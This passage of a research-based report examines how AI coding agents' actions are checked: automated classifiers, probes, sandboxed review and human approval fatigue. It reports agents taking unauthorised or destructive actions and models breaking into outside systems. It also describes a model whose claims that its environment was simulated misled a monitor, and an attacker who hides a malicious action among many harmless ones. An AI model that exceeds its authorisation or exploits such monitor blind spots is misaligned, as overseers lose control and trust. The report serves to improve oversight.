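| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

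The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught. The filter alone caught 93.4% of overeager actions, so the two stages together caught 83% (93.4% × 89%).

Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. If 1 action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 100,000 actions the reasoning stage removes about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about 10 more overeager actions. The stage is worth having if a missed action does less damage than about 780 false alarms. That is probably true for routine coding, since after a false alarm the agent usually just has to retry. It gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to proceed, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The trade looks much worse for a command that could delete a production database.

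The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may do better or worse on those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

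Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The invented company's numbers support this advice. Its reviewers read all 50 infrastructure commands a month and prevent $150,000 of loss. If they read only the commands flagged by an automated check that catches 83% of the bad ones, and still caught 60% of the bad ones they saw, they would prevent $124,500. The company would lose an additional $25,500 a month to save at most 25 hours of review, which are worth $10,000 even at the shadow price of $400 an hour.

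The classifier has changed since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These rates come from a different set of cases, so they don't show that the 17% has fallen to 7%.

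Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, after it stopped more dangerous commands in tests than human approvers did. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system with a different first stage. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and a second AI agent reviews any request to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewing agent checked 720 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the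 other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. It also does not review actions inside the sandbox.

### Checks with the same blind spots

A company can also have two checks examine every action and stop any action that either one flags. Suppose the invented company applied the 83% check to its infrastructure commands while reviewers continued to read them all. If the check and the reviewers missed errors independently, only 17% × 40%, or about 7%, of bad commands would get past both. But if the reviewers also missed every error that the check missed, 17% would get through and the reviewers would add nothing. The company can't tell from the two catch rates alone which case is closer to the truth, so it has to test both checks on the same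 planted errors.

In a staged check, the second stage reviews only what the first flagged, so it can't catch errors the first missed, even ones it would have recognised. Its main job is to clear false alarms. If shared blind spots make both stages wrongly flag the same harmless cases, the second stage does this job badly and adds expense for little benefit.

Both stages of auto mode read the same text, so the second can reason better about a command but has no more information about what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Shall We Approve?* by giving coding agents 682 tasks that could lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Without any approval system, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with between 14.8% and 18.8% under five systems that judge actions from text, including auto mode. The test ran auto mode with a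 different company's model as its classifier, so the product may perform differently.

Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changed. An AI model then reads a short report of the effects and either keeps the changes or reverses them. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless twins that had the same request and command but different code behind them. When Caper's model read the whole conversation without the report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the twins. A stricter text-based check would have blocked even more of the twins. The researchers conclude that such checks fail because of a "lack of visibility"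 rather than because they are too lenient.

Caper cost $0.019 per task, which is less than one second of a reviewer's time at $80 an hour. Without the report, the cost was $0.017. Caper's model typically took about three seconds to decide. But Caper covers only shell commands, and the tests did not include attackers who had adapted to it.

### What the checks cost in computing power

Anthropic has published detailed costs for the classifiers that stop people from using Claude to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions. Testers tried to get past each one, and the researchers counted the serious weaknesses they found:

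| Version | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

In the third version, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and sends it about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit, the formula gives 0.33 + 10% × 1, or 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. Some of the savings came from an updated larger classifier, which had already cut compute to a third before the staged design was added.

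The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so sending fewer exchanges to the second would have saved little. The fourth version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a very small model that uses the language model's activations (its internal numbers) as input. The language model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small language model needs about 8 billion.

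The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines their two scores. The classifier accounts for nearly all the extra computation, so halving the share of traffic sent to it would nearly halve that computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

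The probe also misses different attacks than external classifiers do. Its scores were less closely related to an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it cost less to run.

The tests show that the system became much cheaper without becoming clearly weaker, but not that it became stronger than the third version. The lowest rate in the table comes from a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and at the third version's rate, testers would have found one or two in that many attempts.

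*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends requests with scores in between to a larger model. The combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The savings were smaller in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a probe followed by a larger model matched the larger model's performance at a third to half of the cost.

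Probes can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. A better design missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts. A company that changes the kind of work it gives an AI system should therefore remeasure its checks' catch rates.

Checks that use a full language model can still need little compute compared with the work they check. OpenAI varied the compute available to an AI code reviewer and found that the reviewer caught a large share of serious problems with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. More compute mostly reduced false alarms. The first stage of a staged check can therefore run on little compute.

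### Scanning 481 million transcripts

Staged checks can also search finished work. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and in 2026 the company looked for similar cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done.

The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, which Claude then read. If each transcript took the same compute to read, the second stage used about a fiftieth of the compute needed to read everything. People could not have read even the flagged transcripts, which would have taken about 770,000 hours at five minutes each.

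The first stage worked well for this search because it checked for an internet connection, which a model needs to break into a company over the internet. Skipping the transcript of a model without a connection misses no incidents, but a transcript may not show that the model had one. There is no equally simple test for wrong refunds, because a wrong refund can look much like a correct one.

The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

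### Misled monitors and ambiguous cases

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught three of the incidents. In the most serious one, which involved Claude Mythos 5, one monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

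But the agent's reasoning can also help the monitor. In another incident, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ, though this would take roughly twice as much computing power.

Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged which ones exceeded the user's authorisation.

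Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because the classifier does not check edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The overall catch rate therefore depends on both how many unauthorised actions reach the classifier and how many it catches. About 64% of them must have reached it, and it caught 30% of those, or 19% of the total.

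Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases and Anthropic used actions from real work. They also tested an early version of auto mode. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions should still expect a rate between the two results, and may be able to improve it with little effort by asking staff to name the files or servers they mean.

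Human reviewers can also dismiss real problems that automated checks have caught. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that looked for faults in the tasks used to train its models. People had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could fix them or filter them out. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

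## How much a human reviewer can check well

The invented company assumes that its reviewers catch half of bad code changes and 60% of bad infrastructure commands, however many they have already reviewed that day. People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time may catch far fewer, especially late in a long session.

### A test with 1,053 people

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

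The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | All commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone, because testers blocked only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. They blocked 15% of those it caught.

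Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but not necessarily all of it.

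### Permission prompts in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must come from a preference for another design, but people still seem to read plans and argue with them in a way they don't with single commands.

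According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 of these 105 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

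Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

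### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so engineers guarding their own database might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably find subtle ones harder to spot.

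The comparison of catch rates also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode can't have been blocking indiscriminately, since it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because they are not a random sample. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session at different rates. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would no longer look safer.

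The 1,053-tester result is harder to dismiss. Even if engineers were four times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would catch only 54% of the commands. The result supports replacing routine command prompts with a good automated check. It is much weaker evidence about how well an engineer checks when spending 45 minutes on a code change or reading two or three important commands a day.

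### What the reviewer sees

People outside the software industry did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. The figure rises to 68% if we exclude a phone call to confirm a flight, which few people would mind.

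For another group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. With fewer interruptions, these participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the group that saw everything. They still approved 46% of the actions that went too far, slightly more than the 40% approved by the group that saw everything. An automated check can therefore escalate every action that goes too far without helping reviewers reject more of them.

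Yan also let a third group write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, they blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far.

Better information can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers judged safe and unsafe requests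 in equal numbers, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

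The catch rate rose from 45% with the shortest display to 76% with the best one, but the time per request doubled. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from rearranging it could be chance.

That extra time matters if requests pile up. If 1% of requests were unsafe and these catch rates held, a reviewer would catch about 1.0 unsafe requests an hour with the short description and 0.8 with the best display. A company with a long queue would catch slightly more with the short description, but it would do much better to reduce the number of requests and show more about each.

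Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work without any visible failure. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

### Rare targets and repeated alarms

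In early vigilance experiments, people watched for brief, infrequent signals and tended to miss the rarer ones. Approval prompts, by contrast, stay in view until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes of screening images.

Reviewers are more likely to miss targets that are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with artificial baggage scans in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when they are rare. Eye-tracking research partly explains why. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

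When targets are rare, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, while false alarms usually fall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens mainly because people want more evidence before they raise an alarm, rather than because they lose the ability to spot the target. A reviewer who could recognise a dangerous command in a quiz may therefore approve the same command at work, where nearly everything is harmless.

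If this holds for AI work, automated checks should also help by making reviewers more willing to reject. In the refund example, the screen raises the share of wrong refunds among those reviewed from 2% to 16%, which should make reviewers more willing to reject a refund. Yan's participants showed no such benefit, but seven of the 18 actions they reviewed already went too far, so such actions were never rare.

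Adding reviewers or slowing them down may not stop them from missing rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

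Hospitals have a related problem with computer alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.27 million care reminders sent to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, going from three reminders a visit to five would halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

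But the number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. These findings count against the idea that every request uses up some of a fixed daily supply of attention. They don't rule it out, because the study compared clinicians rather than assigning them different workloads, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes correct. They do suggest removing duplicate requests before addressing the total number.

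Code reviewers may gradually become less careful when checking AI agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly.

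### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated what happens if reviewers do have a limited capacity. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that,

catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − *C*),

until the rate reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

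An automated guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions go through unread. If it is too low, harmless requests tire the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. Turan ran the model on the same 125 coding actions that the three AI personas had labelled:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
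|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating 64–72% of actions.

The same weakness could help an attacker, who might bury one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until the attacker had added about 100.

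Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these results and did not fit it to data from people. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. The relative decline is more realistic, since a fall from 17% to 5% is about 70%, and Turan's curve would produce the same decline at the 50th request if the capacity were about 15. But two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, far more than in normal work, so no company should adopt 64–72% as a target. The model's useful lesson is that an unnecessary request can make a reviewer less likely to read a later, necessary one properly.

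### When a review stops paying for itself

An unreviewed code change costs the invented company $600 on average, so a $60 review costs more than it saves if the catch rate is below 10%. The review would prevent about $82 in losses at the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic's testers achieved, but only $30 at the 5% rate they had late in a session.

Reviewers who read code for 45 minutes should do much better than people clicking through prompts. But the catch rate needed to break even can also rise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) presents accounts from 17 experienced developers of how they supervise coding agents. Some said they had to reread everything whenever an agent fixed a fault, because the fix might have changed something else. If a change needed three full readings, the review would cost $180 and the catch rate would have to be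 at least 30%.

For infrastructure commands, the break-even catch rate is only 0.8%, because each error costs so much. Even a reviewer who caught 5% of bad commands would prevent $250 of loss for $40. The review would pay for itself but fall far short of the 98.3% catch rate that directors want.

### Daily limits, plans, batches and rotation

A reviewer's daily limit should depend on how their catch rate changes over the day. Suppose a code reviewer catches 50% of bad changes in the first four reviews, which makes each review worth $300. The rate falls to 30% in the next two reviews, worth $180 each, and to 8% after that, worth $48 each. The reviewer should therefore stop after six reviews, or four and a half hours. The company has about 10 hours of review to do each working day, and should divide them among three people who do other work for the rest of the day, rather than employ one full-time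 reviewer and a part-time assistant.

No general number exists for how many requests a reviewer can check well. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and the study could not show that the alerts caused the difference. A company can measure its own limit by recording how many requests a reviewer had already handled when each planted error appeared.

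Spreading prompts across more people may help without adding review time. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in their first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, one person who answers 100 prompts will catch 11%, while two people who answer 50 each will catch 17%. Removing most of the prompts would be better, because 17% is still a poor rate.

A reviewer can check the agent's plan instead of each step. Users already reject plans far more often than commands, and one reading can replace dozens of interruptions. But the agent may not follow the plan. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated a good plan as evidence that the work was good. They rarely watched agents in real time, and some accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A company that approves plans should therefore have an automated check compare the agent's actions with the plan and escalate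 any departure.

Batching also cuts the number of prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work, then having a person review all the changes at once. This would help with the invoice example, because the reviewer would see the copied rows and the outgoing file together. Batching works only if nothing irreversible happens before the review, so the email to the auditor would have to wait.

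A batch also has to be readable. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take half an hour and cost $40 at the invented company's rates.

Rotating reviewers keeps one person from reviewing the same agent for months. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation and a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer, but they tested neither. Rotation could make review worse if it brings in people who don't know the work. The developers in the interviews found unfamiliar code slow to review, and some trusted the agent when it used a library they didn't know. The company should rotate reviewers only among people who understand the system.

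### Repairing human approval or replacing it

Because people review approval prompts poorly, Anthropic removes most of them. Mitchell and colleagues would rather change the conditions under which people review. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who let an agent do the work get less practice and become worse at judging that work. They favour enforced breaks, shorter shifts and regular work without AI. They would also automate checks that need no judgement and set firm limits on what an agent may do without approval.

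According to Mitchell and colleagues, the claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated. They also see a risk in training AI on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward smooth explanations over correct work. They base this argument on earlier research and did not test their proposals as a package.

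Passi and Singh agree that a person who approves an agent's actions must also understand the agent, see what it is doing and be able to control it. They want employers to provide time, training and staff for oversight, and to specify who may stop an agent or reject its work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds the objection that users may have little or no control over an AI reviewer that replaces a person. Auto mode partly meets this objection, since organisations can add rules for actions it must never allow.

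The case for keeping people involved is strongest when the danger lies in the method rather than in any single action. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent asked to calculate the average speed of a group of flies used one fly to represent them all. By chance, the answer was close enough to pass. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

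Nothing in that analysis would have triggered a check for dangerous commands. A prompt before each command would probably not have exposed the problem either, and it would have used up the researcher's time. The interviews are limited evidence because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Passi also co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is not independent. Still, their criticism and Anthropic's experiment are more compatible than the disagreement suggests. For routine commands, the automated check has a much better measured record than approval prompts. A developer who no longer answers 100 prompts a day, at 16 seconds each, gains about 27 minutes to read the plan and question the method.

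## Keeping reviewers attentive when the AI is rarely wrong

Even a developer with half an hour to spare needs a reason to use it questioning the agent's work. If the agent is right 999 times in 1,000, a careful reviewer almost never finds an error, and on most days gets the same results as one who approves everything unread. A company can try to motivate reviewers by paying them for accurate results, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

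### The contracting paradox

When AI errors are rare, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking rises sharply because almost every output they check is correct, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a Wharton School publication. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the school named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

A simple model shows how sharply. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe a reviewer who chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. In the simplest version, the reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability *e*, and effort costs the reviewer *e*² ÷ 2 units. If the company pays a reward *R* for each correct final answer, the reviewer's average gain per task is

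*R* × (1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*² ÷ 2.

The reviewer earns *R* × (1 − *p*) without doing anything. Extra effort earns *Rp* per unit and costs *e*, so the reviewer stops at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, the company has to set *R* at 0.5 ÷ *p*:

| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

At the lowest error rate, the company pays the reviewer about 500 units for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125 units. Nearly all of that payment is for answers the AI got right by itself.

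Suppose an uncaught error costs the company 100,000 units and the AI makes errors on 0.1% of tasks. A reviewer with an effort of 0.5 would prevent an average loss of 50 units per task, 400 times what the effort costs. But the company would have to pay about 500 units to get that effort, so it does better to drop the review and accept an average loss of 100 units per task.

Knowledge at Wharton lists this as one of three likely responses. Firms may also limit or delay their use of AI, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last response can make sense in the model. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reward of 10 units per correct answer gets the reviewer to put in full effort and correct every error. The worse AI then costs the company 10 units a task, compared with 100 for the better one without review. The formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* similarly predicts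 that a high-performing algorithm may lead to worse combined results than a weaker one, because people stop paying attention.

### Why cleverer accuracy pay may not help

Yin and colleagues prove two results, the first for linear pay, which rises by the same amount with each correct answer. A reviewer's effort improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong, so the reward for each correct answer has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong. The average payment grows at least as fast, because pay in their model can't be negative.

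That assumption matters because the average cost would be tiny if the company could charge the reviewer 499.6 units for each task and pay back 500 for a correct answer. But one missed error would cost the reviewer about 4,000 times the effort of a review, and hardly anyone would take the job.

The second result covers any scheme in which pay depends only on which final answers are correct and never falls when more of them are. This includes random spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target. The proof has three steps:

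1. Let *w*(*x*) be the average pay at accuracy *x*. A little more effort raises accuracy by an amount proportional to *p*, so pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least a constant divided by *p*.
2. The share of final answers that are wrong, 1 − *x*, is also proportional to *p*. The rate must therefore be at least *C* ÷ (1 − *x*), where *C* depends on the effort the company wants.
3. If the same pay scheme has to work at every AI error rate, this must hold all the way up to perfect accuracy. Adding up the increases gives pay of at least *C* × log(1 ÷ (1 − *x*)), which has no upper limit.

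This minimum rises much more slowly than 1/*p*. For a reviewer who values every unit of pay equally, it rises by the same amount with each tenfold fall in the error rate.

The third step also has an exception, because a company that knows its AI's error rate can design pay for that rate alone. Suppose the rate is 1% and the company pays 82 units for each error-free batch of 100 tasks. The reviewer then does best with an effort of 0.5, which earns the bonus on about 61% of batches. The company pays an average of about 0.5 units a task, instead of 50. But it has to check all 100 answers again to know whether they are correct, and it needs longer batches as the AI improves.

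Paying only for corrections avoids the problem too, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bounty of 500 units for each corrected error produces an effort of 0.5 and costs an average of 0.25 units a task. But the reviewer would collect it about once in 2,000 tasks, and few people stay alert for a reward that rare.

### Sentinel tasks as an incentive

Sentinel tasks, which contain a planted error, make these bounties smaller and more frequent. Yin and colleagues propose that the company pick a small share of tasks at random, show the reviewer a deliberately wrong AI output for each, and pay a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer would know the share and the bonus but not which tasks are sentinels.

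Suppose 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10 units. Each extra unit of effort now earns the reviewer an average of 5% × 10 = 0.5 units, so the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.5 and corrects half the sentinels. The reviewer is as attentive as they would be with an unreliable AI, but the company avoids the losses such an AI would cause. The reviewer gets a bonus about once every 40 tasks, so the company pays an average of 0.25 units a task, whatever the AI's own error rate.

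Reviewers put in more effort when a larger share of their items are sentinels, but they have less time for real work. If the aim is to collect accurate labels, and sentinels cost almost nothing to make, the best share in the model is about 9% for a base payment of 1 unit and a bonus of 10.

In simulations by Yin and colleagues, a method built on sentinels needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to estimate an average from survey data with the same precision, and about 70% less on protein data. But the simulated reviewers followed the researchers' own formula for effort, so the savings depend on real reviewers behaving the same way. In a further test, the method still did better than the alternatives when reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the company expected.

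### The trouble with planted errors

If reviewers can recognise sentinels, they can save their effort for those tasks and ignore the rest. Partial recognition does less damage. In the example, a reviewer who thinks an ordinary task has a 4% rather than a 5% chance of being a sentinel reduces effort on it from 0.5 to 0.4.

Past AI mistakes make the most convincing sentinels because they are real, but a company may not have many. It can create more by altering correct outputs, though these errors may look artificial. When the altered output is a number, a careful reviewer may accept a very small change as within tolerance, while a large one is obvious. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing past mistakes with altered outputs. The sentinels should also contain different types of error, because a reviewer who earns bonuses only for catching wrong totals may stop looking for missing security checks.

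False alarms are a more serious problem when reviewers only approve or reject, because someone who rejected everything would collect every bonus. The model avoids this by requiring the right answer, and a company could require reviewers to identify the fault before it pays the bonus. It could also deduct money when they reject good work.

Sentinels also take up review time. The invented company's reviewers have time for 233 code reviews a month. If 12 of these are sentinels, the reviewers skip 12 real changes, which adds $3,600 in losses. If each sentinel takes an engineer two hours to make and carries a $50 bonus, the company spends up to another $2,520. To break even, it would have to raise the catch rate on the remaining 221 changes from 50% to about 55%. That seems achievable, partly because about 8% of the reviewed changes would contain an error instead of 3%, and people miss fewer errors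 when errors are more common.

A planted error must never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people met this condition by changing only the text on the screen. For code, the company using the AI could plant the bug in a copy that its software can't release. It should also exclude items with planted errors from its estimates of the AI's error rate. If 5% of infrastructure commands contained planted errors, these would outnumber real errors by about ten to one.

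Some reviewers will see sentinels as traps, particularly if managers use the results to discipline people. But the company doesn't have to hide that sentinels exist, since the bonus only motivates reviewers who know about it. Yin and colleagues call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. A company could pay the bonuses on top of full wages and show reviewers the answer immediately after each sentinel.

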